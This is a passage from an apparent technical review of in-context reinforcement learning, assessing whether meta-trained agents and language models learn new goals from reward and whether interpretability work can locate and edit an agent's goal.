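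Kirsch had found a similar shift in image classification. His network was given up to 99 labelled images and had to label the next one. He made the tasks by scrambling pictures of handwritten digits with random matrices and shuffling their labels. The network memorised the training tasks when there were few of them, and used the examples to recognise a training task when there were more. It began to learn new tasks only after training on at least 8,192. A network trained on digits could then learn to classify clothing, getting 62% right after 99 examples, compared with 51% for a conventional network trained on the same examples by gradient descent.

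Both experiments suggest that the same kind of training can produce either task inference or general learning, depending on the number and variety of tasks. An agent may adapt within one episode because it already learned the answer during training. Wang, Shao and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents by how well they eventually perform rather than by how well they perform after a few episodes.

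### Were the tests still too similar or too simple?

Marks had objected that Algorithm Distillation was tested on tasks that were too similar to its training tasks and simple enough to solve by habit. Commenters on Steven Byrnes's post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) discussed whether GLAs and OmniRL avoid that objection. Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, had argued there that a transformer with fixed weights cannot reproduce what a learning algorithm achieves by changing its weights over millions of steps.

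The commenter glazgogabgolab offered the two projects as possible counterexamples, arguing that their training and test tasks were not too similar, but acknowledged that the tasks might be too simple.

Byrnes focused on GLAs. He proposed that the designers stop recording PPO well before it found its best policy, train a GLA on those recordings, and see whether it did better than anything it had been shown. He found it suspicious that the paper reported no test like this. He also asked how a random policy, or one that did nothing, would have scored in the new environments. For the half-cheetah, the calculation above suggests that doing nothing would have beaten the GLA.

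The commenter replied that a GLA had already outperformed its teacher on Ant, citing a chart where its score rose far above PPO's. Byrnes pointed out that PPO had probably run for much longer than the chart showed, so the GLA could have learned from PPO's later successes. He compared this to watching a friend take an hour to work out how to beat a video-game boss, then using the same strategy to beat it in five minutes. The commenter conceded the point about Ant and became less confident about the results in other environments, but still thought they might be real.

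Byrnes's comparison fits OmniRL less well. The model's training included the best actions for hundreds of thousands of random worlds, but never for Frozen Lake or Cliff Walking. It started those tests with an empty context, so it had to find the solution from its own experience. The similarity objection is much weaker against OmniRL, although the shared shape of the worlds is a reason not to dismiss it entirely.

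The simplicity objection still stands, since the largest worlds have 128 states. Some of Byrnes's doubt about long-term learning also stands. In one check, the original network's predictions began to get worse after about 80,000 steps in a single world, though its training sequences had only 12,000. Wang, Shao and colleagues responded with further training on sequences of 512,000 steps. Q-learning has no such limit, and on the pendulum it was still improving long after OmniRL had levelled off.

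### A learning algorithm written by hand

*ICR-RL* (Schiff, Lindenbaum and Efroni, 2025) handles a broad range of tasks without training a network on any RL tasks. Its RL algorithm is written by hand and uses a pretrained network, TabPFN, only for predictions. TabPFN was trained on a large collection of synthetic tables to predict one column from the others. Given some example rows and an incomplete one, it fills in the missing value without changing its weights.

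ICR-RL uses it to estimate the expected return $Q(s, a)$ of each action. Each row of the table describes one step of experience, and the column to predict starts out as the reward $r$. The algorithm then repeatedly replaces that column with

$$y^{(k)} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{k-1}(s', a'),$$

where $Q_{k-1}$ is TabPFN's prediction from the previous version of the table. This is value iteration again, but based on predictions from experience instead of a known $P$. The agent usually takes the action with the highest predicted value and sometimes explores at random.

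Schiff and colleagues tested ICR-RL on Cartpole, on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, and on Acrobot, where a two-part pendulum has to swing upward. Over 250 episodes, it was competitive with DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, and did better than PPO and a related method called TRPO. That is a short run for PPO and TRPO, so the comparison is better evidence of learning speed than of the best level each could reach. Unlike OmniRL, ICR-RL did not need the continuous observations to be divided into cells.

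The main drawback of ICR-RL's breadth is the computation it requires. TabPFN processes the whole table to choose each action, and the computation grows with the square of the table's length. On Mountain Car, the agent did best when the table could hold about 8,000 steps of experience. When the table filled up, the agent learned best if it discarded near-duplicate steps and worst if it discarded the oldest ones. ICR-RL also struggled with sparse rewards, so the designers changed the rewards to give more frequent feedback. Replacing TabPFN with another pretrained network, TabICL, helped considerably on a sparse version of Cartpole. The designers have not tried ICR-RL on camera images or complex robots.

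In ICR-RL, the goal appears only in the reward column. If someone rewrote that column for a new goal and ran the same loop again, the agent would pursue the new goal as effectively as its data and predictions allowed. But changing the rewards partway through a run might not be enough. To save space, ICR-RL adds an episode to the table only if its return is higher than about 95% of the returns used for comparison. If the agent were still pursuing the old goal, its episodes could earn too little under the new rewards to be added, and the table would then never include evidence that the goal had changed.

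## Language models that learn from reward in the prompt

ICR-RL uses a network pretrained on tables. Language models are trained on text about a huge number of games, machines and places, and they can take as input any environment someone can describe in text. They therefore avoid the barrier that kept Vintix II, a transformer trained only on control data, from working in new domains. This makes them promising candidates for learning a new goal from reward in an unfamiliar environment.

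A language model can also get its goal from a written instruction, or by recognising a familiar kind of game and inferring how to win. Suppose a model plays a grid world with a key and a locked door, and soon learns to open the door. It may have followed an instruction in the prompt, applied what it had learned about keys from other games, or inferred the goal from the points it received. To test whether it learns from reward, an experimenter could remove the instruction, keep the key and the door, and give points only for standing in a corner. A model that follows reward should end up in the corner. Skill at following instructions, even in many settings, doesn't show that a model would pass this test.

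### Llama 3.1 on Frozen Lake

In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a language model to play Frozen Lake, one of the games that OmniRL learned without having trained on them. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. The model never sees the map, but receives the number of its current tile and chooses up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. The goal and the holes both end the episode, so the model needs the reward to tell them apart.

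They ran an ordinary RL algorithm on 250 maps and recorded its episodes as training data. They then shuffled the episodes from each map, so the data doesn't show a learner improving, as the histories in Algorithm Distillation do. A training sequence contains 20 to 40 episodes from one map, then switches to another map without warning.

The model learns to predict the return of each move from everything in its context. As in ICR-RL, the target is the move's reward plus the discounted value of the best next move. With rewards multiplied by 30 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a move into the goal has a target of 30 and the move before it has a target of 27. The model's weights stay fixed at test time, so to predict these values on a new map, it has to learn from its context where the goal is.

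| Test | Maps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New maps of the training sizes | 50 maps, 3 to 5 tiles on each side | Success rose from 10% to 90% |
| Larger maps | 50 maps, 6 to 7 tiles on each side | Less success, but some improvement |
| Unannounced change | A different map after 30 episodes, repeated 50 times | Success dropped, then almost fully recovered |
| Crossing paths | 10 maps, with two earlier paths in the context, only one of which reached the goal | The model switched paths and reached the goal on all 10 |

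The rise from 10% to 90% overstates how much the model learned. Rentschler and Roberts made the model explore by adding random moves, because it otherwise tended to settle into poor routes. Every move in the first episode was random, and the share of random moves fell to zero over the first 20 episodes, so even an agent that knew the map from the start would have produced a rising curve. The final 90% is still good evidence of learning, because the model could only have learned a new map from its context. When it failed, it had usually not explored the whole map. It avoided the holes but kept walking the same loop until time ran out.

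The unannounced change is a small case of retargeting, because the goal moved and the model stopped heading for the old position. The model had been trained on similar changes, since its training sequences also switched maps every 20 to 40 episodes. The holes, the start and sometimes the size of the map changed too, so the test doesn't separate the effect of a new goal from the effect of new dynamics.

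Every test took place in Frozen Lake, and the goal was always a single tile with a reward of 1. The model never had to avoid that tile or visit two tiles in order. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge the restriction to one game in their limitations, though the paper's title suggests a much broader scope. They also didn't compare the model with a network trained from scratch, so the study can't show whether Llama's pretraining helped.

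### Scores for past attempts

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) used language models without training them on the test tasks. The model attempts a task and receives a score. The next prompt contains the task description, an instruction, and all the earlier attempts that fit, each followed by the word "Reward" and a number. In one version, the instruction is alternately to produce something unlike every earlier attempt and to produce something that will score higher.

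They compared this with choosing the best of many independent attempts, and with Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which the model writes critiques of its own work.

| Task | Model | With scores | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24: combine four numbers to make 24 | GPT-4.1 | 90% solved within 50 attempts | 49% |
| ScienceWorld: carry out experiments in a text-based world | GPT-4.1 mini | 88 out of 100 | 83 |
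| Write the abstract of an unseen paper from its title | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.59 | 0.46 |

In each case, the prompt stated the goal in words. In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 even generated its own scores, by rating whether each step could still lead to 24. In ScienceWorld, the instructions in one prompt were to change the state of matter of water, and to focus on the substance first. Focusing on the water then earned 66 points, so the reward confirmed a step that was already in the instructions.

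The abstracts are a better test of reward, because the model could not have read them during training. The score was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. Picking the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached only 0.44, while the model given scores kept improving over 200 rounds. The model must have learned something from the scores about the hidden text, or at least about how to score well. This recall score doesn't penalise extra words, so longer abstracts may explain part of the gain. For an abstract of 150 words, going from 0.44 to 0.59 takes about 22 more matches.

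Song and colleagues also ran two controls. In one they set every reward to 0, and in the other they removed the rewards and asked for something different each time. Performance fell in both, but neither control isolates the effect of the reward. Setting every reward to 0 labels all the model's attempts as failures, which is misleading if some were good. The second control changed the instruction as well as the reward.

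They also looked for signs that a model processes the scores in its prompt. They gave past attempts random scores of 1 or 10 and measured attention to each attempt in Qwen3-32B's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text the model draws on. In 597 of 2,048 heads, attention to an attempt varied with its score, compared with about 102 expected by chance. The scores did affect the model's processing, but this doesn't show how much they affected its answers.

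### False, random and missing rewards

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran the controls that were missing. They kept a record of past attempts in the prompt and varied only the scores beside them. The scores were true, random, absent or flipped. Flipping turns the best score into the worst:

$$r_{\text{flipped}} = r_{\max} + r_{\min} - r.$$

For example, a program that passed 90% of its tests appears with a score of 10%.

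Qwen-3.5-9B was tested on two sets of programming problems and on ScienceWorld. The model did clearly better with a record of past attempts and their true scores than with no record. The improvement was nearly the same when the scores were random or left out. With flipped scores, the model did slightly worse on the programming problems, but still much better than with no record.

If the scores had set the model's goal, flipping them should have made it write programs that fail. The programming test is not quite a fair test of this, because the prompt described the scores as success rates on tests, so a score of 0% on a correct program suggests that the score is wrong. In ScienceWorld, the prompt explicitly instructed the model to imitate behaviour with high returns and avoid behaviour with low ones, but flipping the scores still reduced performance only a little. The model apparently kept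 pursuing the written task.

In a second experiment, Kwon, Koh and colleagues gave six models the same five past attempts with true, random and flipped scores. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement from seeing the attempts. In 133, the model improved but did at least as well with random or flipped scores as with true ones. True scores gave the best result in only 14. This count probably understates the models' sensitivity to reward, because ties were counted as insensitive and many results seem to have been tied. If scores had no effect and there were no ties, true scores would come first by chance in about 49 of the 147 cases that improved.

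Their measurements of copying are more informative, because they show both the direction and the size of the effect. They put ten past programs in the prompt and sampled 500 new ones:

| What the prompt contained | Copies of the worst program | Copies of the best program |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Past programs without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Past programs with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
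| True scores, except that the program in question had a flipped score | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True scores, with the program in question placed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |

True scores made the model copy the best program more and the worst program less. But merely showing the worst program made the model more likely to repeat it, and its low score offset only a small part of that increase. The position of the best program mattered far more than its score. Telling the model not to repeat its failures had almost no effect.

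This is a serious problem for retargeting, because an agent with a new goal has to abandon its old behaviour when that behaviour stops being rewarded, and these models tended to repeat whatever was in the prompt. The finding may not hold for the strongest models, since Kwon, Koh and colleagues tested none above 100 billion parameters. They also left out methods that summarise past attempts in words, though the copying disappeared when they tried Reflexion's written summaries.

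Reward matters more when the model has no other way to know the answer. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024), models classified texts and learned from rewards for their choices. With meaningful labels, a model can guess that a message about a missing bank card belongs under "lost card". With abstract labels, it has to learn from feedback which label goes with which kind of message. Models learned from reward in both cases, though Monea and colleagues found that they were poor at reasoning about their errors. As with the eleven-armed bandit's code, the models learned which answers were rewarded, while the kind of task stayed the same.

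### Games that do not state their goal

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of the same name, made up of turn-based games with no stated goal or instructions. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has to find out what its actions do. It must also infer the goal from sparse feedback, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Each game has several levels, and completing one is the main sign that the agent has guessed the goal correctly.

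Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the benchmark, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Some of the other results below come from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, and Strands Agents, which makes its own harness.

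| Model | Harness | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | TNW |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Standard | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning turned off | Provider Adapter | 96.7% | TNW |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% | Faisal |
| Claude Opus 5 | Strands | 99.95% | Strands Agents |

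Memory seems to account for much of the difference, as it did for Algorithm Distillation. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense its context. A model that loses its record of which actions it has tried and what they did has to learn the game again.

Open models can also do well with suitable scaffolding. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the public leaderboard with a system that ran offline on a single graphics card and did not train its weights on the test games. Its agents test guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and any useful scripts in files they can reread.

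These results are a clear exception to the pattern in which agents cope with new goals but not with new rules, because the models mastered new goals and new rules together.

### Where the goal comes from in these games

Reward has a narrower role in ARC-AGI-3 than for an RL² agent. On the first level of a game, the model must reach the goal before it gets confirmation of what the goal is. It can reach the goal by chance or guess it from how the game looks and behaves.

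Completing a level is weak evidence that an agent understood the goal, because systematic exploration can also complete many levels. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) presents an untrained program that records which states it has visited and systematically tries untested actions. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels in the six preview games, far more than the language models of the time. GPT-6 Astra used few actions, so blind exploration is an unlikely explanation for its results, and it was probably guessing well.

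*Twin* (2026) separates guessing the goal from modelling the game. Its agent writes a Python program that simulates the game and revises it until the program reproduces every transition observed so far. The agent then chooses a target state as a hypothesis about how to win, and searches the simulation for actions that lead there. It keeps the hypothesis if reaching the target in the game completes the level, and rules it out and tries another if it reaches exactly that state without completing the level.

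The agent in the four-by-four grid also ruled out goals one by one, but only from a list fixed by its training. A language model can propose a new goal when the others fail. The system as a whole also fits the definition of retargetable search, because it can use the same simulation and search for any target.

On these games, a strong model scored 7.8% when it played directly, 61.1% in an ordinary coding harness and 93.3% with the simulation. The hidden goal was harder to find than the hidden rules. Every move tests the simulation, but the agent gets a positive test of the win condition only when it completes a level.

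In this procedure, the model guesses the goal from other evidence and uses the reward to check its guesses. How well that works depends on whether the model thinks to try the true goal. ARC Prize reports that people can solve all of the games, so each win condition must be one that a person would eventually think of. A stricter test would keep a game's appearance and rules but reward something that its appearance doesn't suggest, such as leaving the door locked and returning to the start. It could also change that reward halfway through, without telling the model, and count how many unrewarded attempts the model makes before it gives up its first idea.

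## Looking inside trained agents for a goal that can be changed

An agent can switch goals on request whether or not it holds its goal separately from its skills, so its behaviour alone cannot show whether the two are separate. Researchers have therefore looked inside trained networks for a representation of the goal and tried to change it by hand. If the goal is separate, changing it should make the agent use the same skills to pursue a different goal.

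Four of these studies examine agents that solve mazes, play Craftax or, in two of the studies, play Sokoban. None of these agents was meta-trained to adapt to reward. Each learned under one reward function, so training didn't require it to infer a new goal from the rewards it received. The studies therefore can't show how an in-context learner uses reward, but they can show whether RL training sometimes produces an internal planner, or a goal that engineers can change without changing the rest of the agent. An in-context learner would need something like both to be a retargetable search.

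### A maze agent steered by one number

The earliest of the four, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), studies an agent with 3.5 million parameters that finds its way through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

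About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations (the numbers a network computes from its input) laid out like the maze. In 11 of these channels, the activations were high where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these 11 channels with ones recorded in other mazes. At the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the agent's preferred move changed in 40% of mazes when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

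They then set one of the 32,768 activations to a large positive value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But it was harder to steer to squares far from its usual route to the corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit. In 13-by-13 mazes, the agent took each correct step towards the chosen square with an average probability of about 0.65, or 0.70 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.65 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time.

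Mini and colleagues describe these channels as a retargetable representation of the goal. But the edit might equally work by making the network detect cheese where there is none, which would change the agent's information but not its goal. Either way, the target is always a place in a maze, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could make the agent avoid cheese or visit two squares in order.

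### Craftax: new goals through new weights

Thomas Bush tried something closer to Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search. In *Searching for Goals*, he studied an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent earns reward for achievements that require it to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools. Bush chose the game because it seemed likely to encourage long-range reasoning that could serve many subgoals. He trained the agent, a transformer with about five million parameters, for a billion steps using PPO.

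Bush first looked for goals in the activations with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some fact, here the agent's current goal, from a weighted sum of activations. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make it clear what to do next. He also added the probes' learned directions to the agent's activations to push it towards other goals, but the agent did not pursue them.

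The equal performance of the two kinds of probe is weak evidence that the network has no internal goal, because the network might store a goal that an observer could also guess from the screen. The failed steering is better evidence, but only against goals stored in a form that linear probes can find.

Bush's second method changed the weights:

1. He trained a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, for example one given only for killing cows. A penalty discouraged large changes to the weights.
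2. He ranked the weights by how much they had changed.
3. He copied only the most-changed weights into the original agent and measured how much of the new reward it collected.

Copying 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) from the retrained agent into the original was enough for the original to do as well. Depending on which weights were copied, it hunted cows, made torches or built bridges across water. So few weights were needed partly because the method penalizes absolute changes, which tends to concentrate the changes in a few weights.

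Bush concludes that the agent has goal-conditioned reflexes that are at least partly retargetable, but no long-range reasoning that could be redirected to a new goal. On this reading, the agent already has immediate responses, such as approaching coal when coal is near. Training on a coal reward strengthens the coal responses relative to the others, so the agent gathers more coal without working out how coal serves any plan. He acknowledges that the results are inconclusive, because the copied weights might also belong to a mechanism that evaluates actions against a goal.

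If the agent stored its current goal in one shared place, training on cows and training on coal should have changed the same weights to different values, and copying both sets of weights into one agent should have caused a conflict. Bush compared the most-changed weights across rewards and across repeated runs with the same reward, and tried copying the weights for two goals at once. He judged that the agent has separate sets of weights for particular goals, and that it was unclear how to use them to give the agent an arbitrary goal.

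The new rewards also differed little from the old ones. All but two were for things that had already earned the agent a reward the first time it did them in each ordinary game, and the other two were for actions that help it explore. The experiment shows that a small change can bring out a familiar behaviour. Since the change came from 50 million steps of further training, it is not retargeting through reward in the sense used here.

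### Sokoban: a planner with a fixed goal

Bush had earlier helped find much stronger evidence of planning in another agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network's designers gave it no model of the game and no planning procedure, but it has spare computing time because it updates its memory three times before each move.

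Bush and colleagues guessed that a planner would keep track of two facts about every square, namely the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either value can also be "never". Linear probes could read both facts from the part of the network's memory that corresponds to the square. Unlike in Craftax, these probes did far better than probes on the raw observation.

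Across the whole board, the probes' outputs look like a plan. Arrows form connected routes from boxes to targets, growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network first forms a short route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the decoded plans predicted its later actions better.

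To test whether the plans affect behaviour, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the squares on the short route, and an arrow towards the long route at its start. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the probes' directions with random ones of similar size:

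| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These edits changed the route but not the goal, since the boxes still had to end up on the targets. Sokoban has few other possible goals, and Bush calls retargeting infeasible in this environment.

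Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the planning in a similar network down to its weights. Some channels, called path channels, store future moves directly, with one direction per channel. Some weights start a path next to each box and target, and others extend it one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Erasing the memory in the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

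The training reward included a penalty of 0.1 per step, but the strength of a stored path does not depend on its length. The agent usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. They call the network a mesa-optimizer because it plans internally and its measure of a good plan differs, harmlessly in this case, from the training reward.

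The network can therefore plan towards targets wherever they are in a level. But the weights that start the backward paths respond to target tiles, so getting the agent to push boxes into corners instead would require changing those weights or making the corners look like targets.

### An in-context learner that follows a direction

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, looked inside an agent that does adapt from reward in its context. They trained a three-layer transformer, like Vintix II, to predict the best action from a record of experience. Some of its tasks were five-by-five grids with the reward in a hidden cell. The cells in each new grid were represented by new random numbers, so the network had to infer from the record which cells were neighbours. A separate exploring program produced the record, so the network never had to search for the reward itself.

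After one rewarded step in the record, the network usually went straight to the reward. In more than 60% of tests, it took a shortcut that was not in the record, compared with 2% for random choice.

Fang and Rajan then checked for the two standard methods of doing this. A value-based learner would hold an estimate of future reward for each cell. They could decode such an estimate from the network, but it matched straight-line distance to the reward better than the number of moves needed, so it probably reflected the network's map of the grid. A planner would need its memories of the cells between itself and the goal. The network chose correctly even when they blocked access to those memories at the moment of decision.

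In a simpler proposed procedure, the network arranges its memories into a map, computes the angle from its current cell to the reward, and moves in that direction. The angle was easy to decode, and the network represented rewarded cells similarly across grids, wherever the reward was. This comes close to a separate goal variable, and it works for any cell. But the goal has to be a place, and in a grid with walls, moving toward the reward could lead to a dead end.

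Other versions of the network learned tree-shaped mazes, where direction doesn't help. In the test maze, only six of the 127 positions require a choice between left and right, and everywhere else the best move is back towards the entrance. The network seems to mark those six positions in its memory, working outward from the reward, and to turn back by default. Fang and Rajan place this outside both textbook categories and contrast it with the planning that Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues inferred from behaviour in the two-step task. I think the network does part of a planner's work in advance by marking the path, then looks up the result. It would have to mark a new path for each new reward, which it can do as long as the reward is a single position in a tree.

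### Switching subgoals with a small insert

The clearest success at changing a goal from inside comes from a network that never received rewards. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the actions of other agents that were visiting coloured places in a set order. The agents' goals were not given in the training data, but linear probes could still read the current subgoal from the grid-world network, with more confidence as the network processed more of the agent's behaviour.

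They froze the network and trained a small insert for each subgoal. Partway through the network, the insert changes the activations $e$ to

$$e + U^{(g)} e,$$

where $U^{(g)}$ is a matrix for subgoal $g$. With one insert active, the network goes to the matching colour. Switching inserts in the right order produced longer sequences of subgoals, in orders that neither the network nor the inserts had trained on, for both a grid world and a simulated ant. The inserts worked best near the middle of the network, which suggests that the later layers turn a subgoal into movements.

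This is good evidence that subgoals and skills can be separate inside a network. But the range of subgoals is limited, because each insert needed labelled examples of a subgoal the network could already reach. Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a second network to find the inserts without labels, then used reward to learn which to activate. This approach solved sparse-reward tasks on which ordinary fine-tuning failed.

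### What RL² agents keep in memory

None of these studies edited the goal of an RL² agent, but two examined the agent's hidden state. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the beliefs an ideal reasoner would hold. On simple bandits, the agents' choices were close to optimal, but their hidden states did not match the ideal beliefs. For example, if an arm with a fixed chance of reward has given a reward on two of four pulls, the order of the results doesn't affect the ideal belief, but it may affect the network's hidden state. Anyone looking for the agent's estimate of the goal would have to separate it from this kind of irrelevant information.

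When Kuo and colleagues also trained the memory to predict upcoming observations and rewards, the memory came much closer to the ideal beliefs. The extra training helped in unfamiliar tasks too. In one game, the agent chooses between two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. The tiger moves about, and the agent can give up some reward for unreliable hints. The agents trained with hints that were right 70% of the time and were then tested with hints that were right 80% of the time. The predictive agents scored −15.9 on average, and the RL² agents scored −25.6.

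Networks trained to predict the best action show a similar gap between good choices and ideal beliefs. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that, on bandit problems, these networks consistently failed tests that any true posterior sampler must pass, even when they performed about as well as one.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, tracked agents' hidden states over time in mazes and video games. Once an agent had adapted to a task, its hidden state settled into a loop that repeated from episode to episode, and it soon returned to that loop after a small disturbance. Similar behaviours had loops of similar shape. Such a loop may help an agent stick to a task, but it combines the agent's goal with its way of pursuing that goal, so it is not obviously a goal that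 someone could replace.

### Prediction errors in language models

Many RL algorithms learn from a prediction error, the difference between the return the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a).$$

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for this prediction error in Llama 3 70B. The model played a small game with two choices per round. Its prompt contained the record of earlier rounds and an instruction to maximise reward. A Q-learning model fitted its choices better than a model that considers only immediate reward. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler features, and found one feature whose activity correlated with the prediction error ($r = 0.58$). Switching this feature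 off made Llama play worse and less like a Q-learner.

So reward in a prompt can produce something like a standard learning signal, at least in a game where the prompt makes reward the goal. But the edit impaired learning and did not give the model a different goal. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports neurons that track expected value and others that track prediction errors, here as a model reasons through a problem.

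A fixed transformer can in principle run such an algorithm for any reward. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes weights with which each layer performs one round of updates on the experience in the context:

$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \sum_i \left( R_{i+1} + \gamma\, w_l^\top \phi_{i+1} - w_l^\top \phi_i \right) \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ describes the $i$-th state and $w_l^\top \phi_i$ is its estimated value after $l$ layers. Suppose state A leads to B, and B leads to a reward of 1. Starting from zero, the first layer gives B a value of 1, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the second gives A a value of 0.9. Each layer carries the news of a reward one step further back, so a shallow network can't carry it far. In Fang and Rajan's tree mazes, the value estimates of their three-layer network were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward. That would fit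 such a limit, but they concluded that the network was not relying on values to choose its moves.

Language models may also respond to objects that merely look like goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B walk to a marked square in a fully visible grid. Probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

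## What the cases share and whether it amounts to search

None of the studies of agents' internals edited the goal of an agent that adapts from reward in its context, so most of the evidence about such agents is still behavioural. The table lists the main cases. A change counts as covered by training if training varied the same feature of the task and sampled a range that included the test.

| Agent and setting | What changed at test | Did training cover it? | Result |
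|---|---|---|---|
| RL², pairs of pictures | Reward: an unseen picture pays | Yes | One trial is enough |
| Algorithm Distillation, Dark Room | Reward: new goal cells | Yes | Finds the goals |
| Vintix II, 45 arm skills | Reward: new goal positions | Yes | 85% of expert level |
| BFM, one ColorGrid environment | Reward: new cell values | Yes, through made-up goals | Adapts |
| RL², navigation | Reward: goals in another quarter of the circle | No | Worse than an untrained network |
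| RL², XLand-MiniGrid | Reward: missing types of goal | No | Much worse than on familiar types |
| Meta-RL, Wind | Reward: goals in the missing quadrant | No | Fails |
| Meta-RL, Walker | Reward: walking backward, crouching | No, one reward throughout | Does not follow the reward |
| MetaBFM in zero-shot mode, Wind | Reward: goals in the missing quadrant | Partly, through made-up goals | Improves for over 20 episodes |
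| Headless-AD, Dark Room | Dynamics: actions with new effects | Yes | High success |
| AdA, XLand | Dynamics: new games, with the goal given | Yes, nearly every rule | Improves over attempts |
| BFM, several ColorGrid environments | Dynamics: many shuffles | Yes | Fails even on training shuffles |
| Algorithm Distillation, Dark Room | Dynamics: actions with new effects | No | Success drops |
| Planner, MechanismGrid | Dynamics: pairs of mechanisms | Partly, one at a time | 42.3% with context, 7.7% without |
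| Vintix II, five new arm skills | Both | No | 18% of expert level |
| GLA, other robots | Both | Partly, through scrambled versions of Ant | Small gains |
| OmniRL, standard RL problems | Both | Partly, through random worlds | 73% to 100% of optimal play |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Both | Unclear | Nearly solves the benchmark |

### Coverage predicts better than the kind of change

Twelve rows change only the reward or only the dynamics and have a plain yes or no in the third column. The rule that agents cope with new rewards but not with new dynamics predicts six of them correctly, no better than chance. The rule that agents cope with whatever training covered predicts eleven. The exact counts deserve little weight because the cases are not a random sample and success means something different in each, but the gap between the two rules is large enough to take seriously.

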